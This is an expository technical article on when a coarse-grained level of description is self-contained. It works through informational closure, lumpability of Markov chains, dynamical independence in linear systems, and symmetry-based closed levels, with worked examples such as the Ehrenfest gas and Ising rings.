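# Informational, causal and computational closure: when a level of description is self-contained

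## What is a self-contained level of description?

When a computer executes the program line `c = a + b`, and the chip is working properly, the value of `c` depends on the values of `a` and `b`, not on which electrons carry those values through the transistors or on the spins of those electrons. Someone who knows `a` and `b` can predict `c`, and a complete physical record of the chip would not improve the prediction. The program's variables follow their own rules, even though the machine consists entirely of hardware. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this line as its model of a self-contained level of description.

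A large-scale description is self-contained, or closed, when the finer description underneath it adds nothing for some stated purpose, such as predicting what happens next. Much of science takes closure for granted. Engineers work with the pressure and viscosity of a fluid without tracking its molecules, and economists treat a company as a single entity. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, treats closure as the condition for a level of nature to be well defined. But closure can fail, wholly or partly. Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* gives the example of genetic mutations. Many make no difference to a person's health, but one wrong letter can be catastrophic, so a description in terms of tissues and organs sometimes leaves out what matters.

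### Micro process, coarse-graining, supervenience

To test for closure, one must first specify two levels. The *micro process*, written X, is the most detailed time series under consideration, with one state $X_t$ at each time step. The choice of micro process can affect the result. For a laptop, it might be the electrons or the voltages on the logic gates, and a level that is closed with respect to the voltages need not be closed with respect to the electrons.

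A *coarse-graining* is a rule f that assigns each micro state one macroscopic value, so that $Z_t = f(X_t)$. Usually very many micro states share a value. The rule can also take a stretch of history as input instead of a single state. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of both from neuroscience. A population code groups together many momentary states of a set of neurons when those states represent the same content. A firing rate counts a neuron's spikes over an interval, and this count is steadier than the random gaps between individual spikes. Rosas and colleagues call coarse-grainings of single states spatial and those of histories spatio-temporal, and some of their theorems hold only for spatial ones.

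Because f is a function, the macro-level Z cannot change unless the micro-level X changes, though X can change without changing Z. Philosophers say that Z *supervenes* on X. *Pancomputationalism* (2025) examines the reverse thesis, that physical processes supervene on computations, and draws the consequence that a faithful computer model of a hurricane would have to be a hurricane. But two different physical processes can perform the same computation, so the computation does not determine the physics. *Pancomputationalism* also notes that one physical process can count as carrying out two different computations, which complicates the claim that computations supervene on physical processes. Giving f removes this complication because f specifies which reading of the physical states is meant. A reference to "the" macro level of a system is therefore incomplete without f.

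Supervenience is also a weak requirement, because every coarse-graining meets it, even one that sorts a laptop's states by whether a particular electron is in the left half of the case. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975, and all of these groupings supervene on the states. Quanta Magazine quotes Chris Adami, a physicist at Michigan State University, complaining that the macroscale is "just degrees of freedom that you've invented", which is fair if supervenience is the only test. Closure distinguishes some coarse-grainings from others, because whether a given f is closed depends on how X changes over time and not on anybody's preference.

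### Three questions about a macro level

Rosas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure, and each answers a different question about Z.

Z has *informational closure* if one can predict its future as accurately from its own past as from the past of X. In the laptop example, measuring all the electron energies generally would not make the program's output more predictable.

Informally, a level of description has *causal closure* if interventions on macro variables alone can bring about every macro outcome that any intervention could. For example, a person who wants a different output from a program edits the program, and steering individual electrons would not make the edit more reliable. In a glass of water, the macro intervention of warming the whole glass is easy, while setting the momentum of one chosen molecule is close to impossible. The formal definition that Rosas and colleagues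 give does not mention interventions, but compares two predictive models of Z, one built from macro histories and one from micro histories. They warn that this definition supports claims about intervention only where X describes the system in full.

The third question is whether Z carries out a computation of its own. In Quanta Magazine, Fernando Rosas gives the example of an elevator. Its current floor, its direction of travel and the buttons already pressed, together with the next button pressed, determine what it does. One can build a machine of this kind for any time series. Each of the machine's states, called causal states, groups together all histories that give the same forecast. Z has *computational closure* when merging states of the machine for X yields the machine for Z.

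### Information in bits

All three criteria use a few quantities from Shannon's information theory, which the addition `c = a + b` can illustrate. Here a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(c) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits. The sum c takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

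*Mutual information* is the drop in that uncertainty when one learns something else. After learning a, only the coin b remains unknown, so the entropy of c falls from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, and $I(a;c) = 0.5$ bits. *Conditional mutual information* is the further drop when one already knows a third thing. Given a, learning b removes the last bit of uncertainty, so $I(b;c\,|\,a) = 1$ bit. The two add up to the 1.5 bits of information that a and b together carry about c. This addition rule, called the chain rule, always holds.

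Now let e be the state of every electron in the chip. On a working machine, a and b determine c, so $I(e;c\,|\,a,b) = 0$. The electrons carry all 1.5 bits of information about c because they carry a and b, but they add nothing once a and b are known. Every statement of informational closure has the same form as this equation.

One more rule fixes which way the comparison can go. Suppose a program computes a flag w from c and from nothing else, with w = 1 when c is zero. Then w carries about 0.31 bits about a, less than the 0.5 bits that c carries. The *data-processing inequality* says that this is general: processing a variable can lose information about something else and can never create it. Since the past of Z is a processed version of the past of X, it follows that

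$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z)\ \le\ I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z).$$

A macro level's past can predict that level's future at most as well as the micro level's past can. The macro level is informationally closed when the two predict it equally well. Otherwise, by the chain rule, the shortfall equals the conditional mutual information between the micro past and the macro future given the macro past. This quantity, measured in bits, is the *closure gap*. Any measure that ranks a macro level above its own micro level must therefore measure something other than this predictive power.

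### A chain with four states

The simplest processes with dynamics are *Markov chains*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. A *transition matrix* lists them, with the row for the present state and the column for the next one. Rosas and colleagues use a chain with four states, here numbered 1 to 4:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

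From 1 or 2 the chain jumps to 3 or 4 with equal probability, and from 3 or 4 it jumps back to 1 or 2. A *stationary distribution* assigns each state a probability that stays the same after one step of the chain. Here, each state has probability 1/4. Calculating entropies requires such a distribution because they are averages over states, weighted by how often each state occurs.

Merging states 1 and 2 into a macro state A, and 3 and 4 into B, gives a macro process Z that alternates A, B, A, B. Its next value has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the present value removes all of it. Knowing the exact micro state removes the same 1 bit, so the closure gap is zero. The micro state has an entropy of 2 bits. The coarse-graining discards the bit that specifies which member of the pair the chain is in, but this bit has no effect on any later state. Rosas and colleagues note that the micro chain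 also carries exactly 1 bit about its own future, which makes Z a more compact version of the same process.

Closure fails if state 2 jumps to 1 or 2 instead of 3 or 4, with the other rows unchanged. The stationary probabilities become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The chain now always leaves A from state 1 and always stays in A from state 2. Someone who sees only the letters cannot tell these two states apart, however long the record, because every step that ends in A lands on 1 or 2 with equal probability. That observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next letter when the chain is in A, which is two thirds of the time, and none when it is in B. Someone who sees the micro state has no uncertainty about the next letter, so the closure gap is 2/3 of a bit. The sequence of letters is still a Markov chain, with an even chance of leaving A at each step, and the first observer could not tell from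 it that anything was missing.

The change destroyed a symmetry. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the original matrix the same, but not the altered one. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves for Markov chains in general that if relabelling the states by every member of a group of symmetries leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, then merging the states that those symmetries exchange gives an informationally closed macro process. His example is a six-state chain with the symmetries of a triangle, where each subgroup of the symmetries yields a closed level and larger subgroups yield coarser ones.

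A level can have a gap of zero without being interesting. If we merge 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 in the original chain, the next macro value is a fair coin toss whatever the present state. Knowing the micro state doesn't help predict it, so the gap is zero. Rosas and colleagues give another example, a process with a component of pure noise. The noise passes the test for informational closure but has no causal structure. They address this by looking at the machine for Z, which has a single state in such cases.

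### Where the criteria come from

The oldest part of the theory comes from the textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), in which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when a Markov chain remains a Markov chain after states are merged. They called this property lumpability. From 1989, starting with a paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young, physicists developed computational mechanics, the study of the simplest machine that accounts for a given time series. Informational closure started as an idea about organisms. Nils Bertschinger and co-authors proposed in 2006 that a system Y is closed towards its environment E when $I(Y_{t+1};E_t\,|\,Y_t) = 0$, meaning that the environment adds no information about the system's next state beyond what its current state provides. A follow-up, *Autonomy* (2008), conditioned on the environment's history instead and measured how much information consecutive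 states of the system share. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues then applied the question to levels rather than organisms, and compared four ways of defining a closed description for discrete systems. Chang and colleagues, looking for the scale at which brain activity becomes conscious, used the same formula with the micro state in place of the environment, though an environment lies outside the system and a micro state includes everything in the macro state. Rosas and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2024. They proved that informational and causal closure, as they define them, are equivalent, and that for spatial coarse-grainings both imply computational closure, but computational closure does not imply them.

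We need such a test for neural networks because, as Rosas and colleagues remark of deep learning, a full description of the components may not reveal which level matters, even though engineers can read every weight and activation. Researchers who describe a network by its features, meaning directions in its activations that each represent one property of the input, are proposing a coarse-graining. If that coarse-graining is not closed, the network's next step depends partly on activity that the description leaves out.

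## When can a macroscopic variable predict its own future as well as the full state can?

Informational closure requires that a forecaster with the complete micro record up to the present, $X_{\le t}$, has no advantage over one with only the macro record, $Z_{\le t}$, however many steps L of the macro future the forecast covers:

$$I(X_{\le t};\,Z_{t+1:t+L}\mid Z_{\le t})=0\quad\text{for every } L.$$

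The left-hand side is the closure gap over L steps.

### Equal information and equal forecasts

By the chain rule, the gap is the information that the micro past carries about the macro future minus the information that the macro past carries about it, and Rosas and colleagues define closure by setting the two equal. Equal totals might seem to leave room for cancellation, with the micro forecaster doing better after some histories and worse after others. Rosas excludes this by rewriting the gap with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a forecast q is from the correct probabilities p:

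$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The gap is the average divergence between the two forecasts:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(Z_{t+1:t+L}\mid X_{\le t})\,\big\|\,p(Z_{t+1:t+L}\mid Z_{\le t})\big)\Big].$$

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so at a closed level both forecasters give the same probabilities after every history that can occur.

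If the one-step gap is zero at all times, the gap is zero at every horizon, as the definition requires. The chain rule splits an L-step forecast into L one-step forecasts, each of which can use the macro values already revealed. The original micro record is part of the record available at each later step, so if the later record adds nothing to the forecast, the original adds nothing either. The same argument shows that in a stationary process the L-step gap is at most L times the one-step gap.

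### Two chains with the same macro record

Here is a Markov chain with a small gap:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3&0\\0.3&0.3&0.3&0.1\\1/30&1/30&1/30&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row and each column adds up to 1, so the stationary distribution gives each state probability 1/4. We merge states 1, 2 and 3 into A and call state 4 B.

Any step that ends in A ends in 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, wherever it began. Someone who sees only the letters therefore regards the three states as equally likely when the chain is in A, whatever the earlier letters were. The letters form a Markov chain that moves from A to B with probability 1/30 (a third of 0.1) and from B to A with probability 1/10. The entropy of the next letter is 0.211 bits from A and 0.469 bits from B. Weighting these by 3/4 and 1/4 gives 0.275 bits.

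Someone who sees the micro state knows more. From states 1 and 2 the chain is certain to stay in A, and every departure from A starts in state 3. The next letter has zero entropy from states 1 and 2 and 0.469 bits from states 3 and 4, which averages to 0.234 bits. The gap is the difference, 0.041 bits. Comparing the forecasts state by state gives the same answer:

| Present state | Chance of B next, given the state | Chance of B next, given the letters | Divergence (bits) |
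|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/30 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/30 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/30 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.041 bits. Before any observation, the next letter has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The macro past provides 0.536 bits of information about it and the micro past provides 0.577, so the letters capture about 93% of the available predictive information. In this chain, the micro state's advantage lasts only one step. Once the next letter is known, the old micro state gives no further information about which of states 1, 2 and 3 the chain has reached. Knowing today's micro state therefore adds 0.041 bits in total, whether the forecast covers one step or a hundred.

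If states 1, 2 and 3 instead all have the row (29/90, 29/90, 29/90, 1/30) and state 4 keeps its row, the chain still leaves A with probability 1/30 and B with probability 1/10. Every sequence of letters has the same probability as before, but the three states in A now give the same probabilities for the future, so the gap is zero.

No statistical test on the letters could distinguish the two chains with any amount of data, so macro data alone cannot show that this level is closed. Both macro processes are Markov, the property studied in the theory of lumpability, so finding that property in the data doesn't establish closure either.

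Macro data do put a ceiling on the gap. One step ahead,

$$\text{gap}=H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_{\le t})-H(Z_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t}),$$

and the second term cannot be negative, so the gap is at most the uncertainty that the macro past leaves, here 0.275 bits. A third micro process reaches this ceiling. Let each micro state consist of the present letter and the next one, drawn in advance. The letters keep the same statistics, but the micro state now gives the next letter away completely. Macro data can therefore establish closure by themselves only when the macro process predicts itself perfectly and the ceiling is zero. If a discrete micro process is deterministic, the second term vanishes, and any unpredictability left in the macro process is a failure of closure.

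### The macro level may need its memory

In both chains the present letter was as useful as the whole macro record, but this is not always true. Suppose a system runs through a cycle a → b → c → d → a, starting at a random point, and we merge a with b into A and c with d into B. The macro record then repeats the pattern A, A, B, B. The present letter alone doesn't help predict the next one, because each letter is followed by A half the time and B half the time. The micro state determines the next letter, so a comparison that used only present values would give a gap of 1 bit, the largest possible for two letters.

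The last two letters are enough to close the gap, since the sequence A, A is followed by B, and B, A is followed by A. The macro past therefore predicts the macro future perfectly, and Z is informationally closed even though its present value isn't enough. For a Markov micro process, a level that passes the test with only its present value also passes it with its whole past, but the cycle shows that the converse is false. An analyst who knows the full micro state but conditions on too little macro history will therefore overestimate the gap, and may report one where none exists.

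A larger system can have a closed level that needs no memory. Rosas analyses Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory in which n neurons, each in state +1 or −1, settle into one of m stored patterns. The macro variables are the overlaps between the present state x and each stored pattern $q_\mu$:

$$z^\mu=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}q^\mu_j x_j.$$

With the usual choice of connection weights, neuron i receives a total input of $\sum_\mu q^\mu_i z^\mu$. The neurons' present states affect the next step only through the m overlaps, so the overlaps are closed. This is an approximation because the network has no self-connections. Their absence subtracts $(m/n)x_i$ from each neuron's input, which is negligible only when there are many more neurons than patterns.

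Rosas also ran simulations, with networks of 20 × 20 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. He grouped the overlaps according to the symmetries of a square. One grouping, for example, recorded only which letter the network was retrieving. He used each grouping to predict its own value 250 steps later. The groupings based on symmetry predicted themselves substantially better than random groupings with the same number of values. This agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than finding that the micro state predicts a grouping's future no better than the grouping itself does.

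### From organisms to levels

The original test that Bertschinger and co-authors proposed in 2006 compared a system with its environment, and a system that has nothing to do with its environment passes it trivially. To exclude such cases they defined *non-trivial informational closure*, which subtracts the information that the environment adds from the information that it carries:

$$I(Y_{t+1};E_t)-I(Y_{t+1};E_t\mid Y_t).$$

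This is large when the environment E provides information about the next state of the system Y that Y already contains. An animal whose internal clock tracks the time of day would be an example.

In 2014 Biehl, Salge and Polani, in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, compared a high-level process with the low-level process beneath it, using only present values. They then added a second high-level process. *Interaction closure* from Y to Z holds when Y predicts the next value of Z as well as the whole micro state does. In its weak form,

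$$I(Z_{t+1};X_t\mid Y_t)=0.$$

The strong form puts $X_{t+1}$ in place of $X_t$, so Y must predict the next value of Z as well as the next micro state does. One example is a six-state chain that contains a sensor and a memory it writes to, each with two possible values. The memory's present value leaves 0.957 bits of uncertainty about its next value, but the sensor's present value determines the memory's next value exactly. The two variables together still predict the sensor's next value less well than the full state does. When the memory reads 1 and the sensor reads 2, the chain is in state 2 or state 3, and the two readings don't distinguish these states. The sensor will read 1 next with probability 1/3 from state 2 and 1/2 from state 3. A link between two macro variables can therefore be closed even when the pair, taken as a level of its own, isn't.

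Chang and colleagues combined the comparison between levels with the older comparison between system and environment. In their theory of consciousness, a conscious process must be closed with respect to the micro system and its environment together, and also non-trivially closed with respect to the environment. Only the first requirement concerns levels of description, and one can adopt it without accepting the theory.

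Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth use the term *dynamical independence* for a one-step closure gap of zero, and call the gap itself the *dynamical dependence*. (Information theorists also call it the transfer entropy from X to Y.) Where a system has an environment, Barnett and Seth give both forecasters the environment's past:

$$I(Y_t;\,X_{<t}\mid Y_{<t},E_{<t})=0.$$

This treats inputs more leniently than Chang and colleagues do. If a program stores the last key pressed, the stored key cannot be used to predict the next one, because a person outside the machine chooses it. The program fails the first requirement of Chang and colleagues if the environment's past helps to predict the next key. It can still be dynamically independent of its hardware if the state of the transistors doesn't improve the prediction once the forecaster knows what has happened outside the machine.

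Relabelling the states of either level one-to-one doesn't change the measure of dynamical independence, so the units of measurement don't matter. Dynamical independence is also transitive under mild conditions. If Y is independent of X, and a coarser variable W is independent of Y, then W is independent of X, so a hierarchy of closed levels can be built and checked one level at a time.

Deterministic systems with continuous states need a different definition, because the entropies involved diverge. Barnett and Seth suggest asking whether the macro variables obey their own equation of motion. In an isolated galaxy, for example, the stars' mean position and total momentum do, because total momentum never changes and the mean position moves at a constant velocity. An arbitrary function of the stars' positions almost certainly would not. The drawback is that this definition gives only a yes or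 no answer, without measuring how far a variable falls short.

### Searching for closed levels in linear systems

All the tests so far start from a given coarse-graining. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) proposed searching for one instead, by finding the macro functions on which the micro variables have the least predictive influence. It also pointed out that a set of macro variables can be highly independent of the micro level jointly even when the individual variables are less so. Barnett and Seth worked out the search in detail for linear systems.

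Suppose that n micro variables follow a linear rule with noise, $X_t=AX_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, and that the macro variables are m weighted sums of them, $Y_t=LX_t$. One can then compute the gap from forecast errors. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors in forecasting X one step ahead from the full micro past, and V the covariance matrix of the errors when the forecaster has only the past of Y. The measure, known as *Granger causality*, compares the macro part of each:

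$$F=\ln\frac{|LVL^{\mathsf T}|}{|L\Sigma L^{\mathsf T}|},$$

where the bars denote determinants. With one macro variable, this is the logarithm of a ratio of two error variances. With Gaussian noise, F is exactly twice the closure gap, measured in natural units; dividing F by 2 ln 2 gives the gap in bits. To find V one solves a Riccati equation, the matrix equation that engineers use to work out how well a partly observed system can be tracked.

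Suppose a system has two variables. The second is fresh noise with variance 1 at every step, and the first is the second's previous value plus fresh noise, also with variance 1. If Y is the first variable, its own past doesn't help predict it, so the error variance is 2. The micro past includes the second variable's previous value, which reduces the error variance to 1. So F = ln 2, and the gap is half a bit.

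A search also needs to know when the gap is exactly zero. Let the rows of M span the directions that L discards. Then Y is closed when

$$LAM^{\mathsf T}=0,$$

meaning that nothing in the discarded directions feeds into the directions that L keeps. Take two variables with coefficients

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}$$

and let Y be their sum. The next value of the sum is (a + c) times the first variable plus (b + d) times the second, plus noise. If a + c = b + d, only the sum matters and Y is closed. Otherwise the way in which the total divides between the two variables affects what the total does next.

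If the system's next state depends on more than one previous step, the same equation must hold for the coefficient matrix of every lag. With one lag, there are as many equations as free parameters in the choice of L, so we can generally expect solutions, though some may be complex and so correspond to no real variable. With two or more lags, the equations outnumber the parameters, so a system with randomly chosen coefficients will almost never have an exactly closed linear level. Barnett and Seth therefore look for the variables with the smallest gap at each m.

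Barnett and Seth tested the search on a simulated system with nine variables and seven lags. The variables formed three modules, {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Influence ran only from the first module to the second and from the second to the third. The first module should be closed, and so should the first two together, since neither set receives anything from outside. For each number of macro variables from one to eight, the program made 100 searches from random starting points. Each search altered L at random, kept the change if the gap didn't grow, and adjusted the size of the next change. The program found gaps of zero only at two and six macro variables, exactly where expected. At five it found a nearly closed level. Many searches stopped at a choice of L that no small change would improve but that was not the best available, so a single search is weak evidence. The computation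 took about 40 minutes on a 12-core workstation. With a preliminary search that took less computation, they could handle about 100 variables. Barnett's home page, *Dr. Lionel Barnett*, lists the 2023 paper with a MATLAB implementation.

*Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* applies the method to recordings of brain activity from 14 participants, awake and under propofol, xenon or ketamine. The micro process consisted of 46 signals reconstructed from electrodes on the scalp. For each participant and condition, the researchers searched for the combinations of two to nine macro variables with the smallest dynamical dependence, again with 100 runs each. They found that the organisation of these variables across scales fragments under anaesthesia. The gap in this study is relative to the 46 signals, each of which pools the activity of very many neurons.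 A small gap means that the signals predict a macro variable's future little better than its own past does, but the individual neurons might still predict it much better.

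## When does a coarse-grained Markov chain remain Markov, exactly or nearly?

For a Markov chain, one can check whether a macro level is self-contained by adding up entries of the transition matrix. Call the set of micro states that share a macro value a *block*. Kemeny and Snell's condition is that all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each block:

$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)\quad\text{for every block }B\text{, whenever }f(x)=f(x').$$

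The individual entries can differ. In the matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.3&0.5\\0.4&0.1&0.5\\0.6&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

states 1 and 2 can form a block although their rows are different, because each moves to state 3 with probability 0.5 and stays within the pair with probability 0.5.

If the condition holds, the shared totals form a transition matrix, and the macro process is a Markov chain with that matrix wherever the micro chain starts. This is *strong lumpability*. It implies informational closure, since knowing the exact state as well as the block doesn't improve predictions of future blocks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, state the condition as a requirement that evolving the micro state for a step and then coarse-graining it gives the same distribution over blocks as coarse-graining first and then applying the macro law.

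Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems call this condition *probabilistic bisimulation*. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines it as a grouping of states in which all members of a class have the same label and the same probability of moving to each class. The labels record which differences between states matter to the user. Without them, putting every state into one class would always satisfy the condition.

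### Weak lumpability and longer memory

A chain is *weakly lumpable* if the macro process is Markov for at least one starting distribution. The previous section's chain with a gap of 0.041 bits is weakly but not strongly lumpable. Three of its states form block A, and the chain can leave A only from state 3. If the chain starts from the stationary distribution, the sequence of block labels is a Markov chain that leaves A with probability 1/30 at each step. But if the chain starts in state 3, it leaves A at the first step with probability 1/10, and if it starts in state 1, it cannot leave at the first step. A chain that starts in A has a 1/30 probability of leaving at the first step only if state 3 has a third of A's starting probability.

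Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, give a test for strong lumpability in terms of entropy. They consider stationary chains that are irreducible, meaning that every state can eventually lead to every other, and aperiodic, meaning that the chain does not return to its states only at multiples of some fixed period. Such a chain is strongly lumpable exactly when

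$$H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)=H(Z_{t+1}\mid X_t).$$

Like the closure gap, the difference between the two sides is an average divergence between micro and macro forecasts. In an irreducible chain every state counts towards this average, so it is zero only if all the states in each block lead to the same macro forecast. One calculation under the stationary distribution therefore shows whether the coarse-grained chain is Markov for every starting distribution. If the chain has transient states, which it eventually leaves for good, the test can miss a violation because those states have no weight in the average.

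Geiger and Temmel extend the definition to macro processes that need the last k values. A chain is strongly k-lumpable if the last k macro values give the same forecast as the whole macro record, with the same probabilities for every starting distribution. Their test compares two forecasters who have both seen the latest k − 1 macro values. One also knows the exact micro state k steps before the value to be forecast, and the other knows only its block:

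$$H(Z_k\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{k-1},X_0)=H(Z_k\mid Z_0,\dots,Z_{k-1}).$$

One of their examples, with states 1 and 2 in block A and states 3 and 4 in block B, is strongly 2-lumpable:

| Present state | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

State 1 moves to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and never to B. State 2 moves to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and to B with probability 0.5. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 equals that of 0.3 to 0.2, so after the letters A, A the chain is in state 1 with probability 0.6, whichever state in A it came from. After B, A it is in state 1 with probability 0.8. The probability that B comes next is therefore 0.2 after A, A and 0.1 after B, A. From B the chain moves to A with probability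 0.25, whatever came before. The last two letters thus predict the next one as well as any longer history does.

This level is still not closed. The letters leave 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the next letter, while the present micro state leaves 0.55, so the gap is 0.18 bits. For k of 2 or more, strong k-lumpability means that micro detail from k steps ago no longer improves the forecast, but the present micro state still may. The four-step cycle in the previous section also needs two letters, but its gap is zero. Strong k-lumpability guarantees closure only when k = 1.

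### Counting molecules

The Ehrenfest model, a standard model of diffusion, is strongly lumpable. A gas of n molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability q. The micro state lists the chamber of every molecule, so there are $2^n$ micro states. Let z be the number of molecules in the left chamber.

Every list with z molecules on the left has exactly z possible moves that lower the count, each with probability q/n. The other n − z moves raise it. The macro law is

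$$P(z\to z-1)=\frac{qz}{n},\qquad P(z\to z+1)=\frac{q(n-z)}{n},\qquad P(z\to z)=1-q.$$

The condition holds because it makes no difference which molecules are on the left. With 40 molecules, about 1.1 trillion micro states reduce to 41 macro states. On average, the excess of z over n/2 is multiplied by 1 − 2q/n at each step, so the gas tends to spread evenly. Rosas and colleagues point out that a simulation of the count alone is exact.

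Rosas uses the model to estimate how much computation closure saves an observer who has noisy readings of every molecule's position. He calculates that a machine performing $10^{18}$ operations per second would take about fourteen days to update a probability for each of the $2^{40}$ micro states, but only a few femtoseconds to update the probabilities for the count. The fourteen-day estimate assumes a program that multiplies by every entry of the transition matrix. Nearly all the entries are zero, because each state leads only to itself and 40 others. A program that skips the zeros needs about $4.5\times10^{13}$ operations, which take about 45 microseconds on the same machine. The number of operations still grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and with 100 molecules even this program would need about four million years.

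Rosas notes that an observer who keeps only the total of the noisy readings at each step can know less about the true count than one who keeps the individual readings. Closure concerns predictions from the true state, and it does not guarantee that one can coarse-grain measurements without losing information.

### When is the energy of a magnet closed?

Rosas and colleagues also claim closure for the energy of an Ising model, a collection of magnetic spins that each point up or down. The spins follow *Glauber dynamics*, in which a randomly chosen spin flips at each step with a probability that increases with how much the flip would lower the energy. The proof assumes that permuting the spins leaves the energy unchanged. This is true if every spin interacts equally with every other, because the energy then depends only on how many spins point up. The spins are then interchangeable, like the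 molecules in the Ehrenfest gas.

Even then, two different numbers of up spins may have the same energy, and closure requires both to have the same probability of moving to each energy. With equal interactions and no external field, the only such pairs are k and n − k up spins. Reversing all the spins turns one into the other, so the energy is closed. An energy function that gave two counts the same value by coincidence could satisfy the assumption about permutations and still not be closed.

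In the usual Ising model, each spin interacts only with its neighbours, so moving spins around generally changes the energy. Take six spins in a ring, and let each neighbouring pair contribute −1 to the energy if the spins agree and +1 if they disagree. When all the spins agree, the energy is −6. Reversing one spin, two adjacent spins or three adjacent spins produces two disagreeing pairs and an energy of −2 in every case, but the possible next steps differ:

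| Reversed spins | Energy | Flips that lower it | Flips that leave it unchanged | Flips that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two adjacent | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Three adjacent | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If one spin is reversed, the next step flips it back and returns the energy to −6 with a probability between 1/12 and 1/6, depending on the temperature. If three adjacent spins are reversed, the energy cannot return to −6 in one step. The energy is therefore not lumpable, because these two configurations have the same energy but different probabilities of moving to −6.

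The gap remains even when past energies are remembered. When the energy has just risen from −6 to −2, exactly one spin differs from the rest. If the energy is still −2 one step later, either nothing flipped or the reversed region grew to two spins, and the record of energies is the same in both cases. Rosas and colleagues restate their conclusion for "an Ising model" without the assumption about permutations, but the conclusion does not hold for models with neighbour interactions.

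### Where lumpable partitions come from

The ring does have closed levels. Rotating it, reflecting it or reversing all its spins leaves every energy unchanged, and therefore also the probabilities of the Glauber dynamics. Merging arrangements that these operations turn into one another reduces the 64 micro states to 8 classes. The theorem by Rosas from the first section guarantees that these classes are closed. One, two and three adjacent reversed spins belong to three different classes. Grouping by energy merges them, which is why it does not give a closed level.

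The proof for Markov chains is short. Suppose that an operation g relabels the states and leaves the transition probabilities the same, so that P(gx, gy) = P(x, y). Let B be an *orbit*, the set of all the states that a group of such operations can reach from a given one. Then

$$\sum_{y\in B}P(gx,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(gx,gy)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y).$$

The first equality holds because g only shuffles the members of B, and the second because of the symmetry. So x and gx have the same total probability of moving to B, as Kemeny and Snell's condition requires.

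Rosas also proves a version for processes with memory. He averages the probabilities of future micro paths over every way of applying the group's operations to the states along the path. The average gives the probability of the macro path, up to a factor that is the same for all micro histories. The macro level is closed exactly when applying the operations to the past states doesn't change the average.

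A *subgroup* is a smaller set of symmetries that is itself a group. It exchanges fewer states, so its orbits lie inside those of the full group, and it gives a finer closed level. Rosas shows that the coarser level is also closed with respect to the finer one. The finer level is a coarse-graining of X, so by the data-processing inequality its past cannot carry more information about the coarser level's future than X's past does. Because the coarser level is closed, X's past adds no information about that future beyond what the coarser level's own past provides, so the finer level's past adds none either.

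If 20 of the 40 molecules in the Ehrenfest gas are red and 20 are blue, exchanging molecules of the same colour gives a level with two counts and 21 × 21 = 441 states. Exchanging any molecules gives a single count with 41 states. Rosas and colleagues had found nested levels by direct calculation in a random walk on a network with communities, where all links inside communities have one weight and all links between them have another. The label of the walker's community is closed, and so is the community's size. With two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the 80 nodes reduce to 5 labels and then to 2 sizes. Exchanging nodes within a community gives the labels, and also exchanging whole communities of equal size gives the sizes.

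Different subgroups can give the same level. For three states at the corners of a triangle, rotations alone merge all three, so adding reflections gives the same level.

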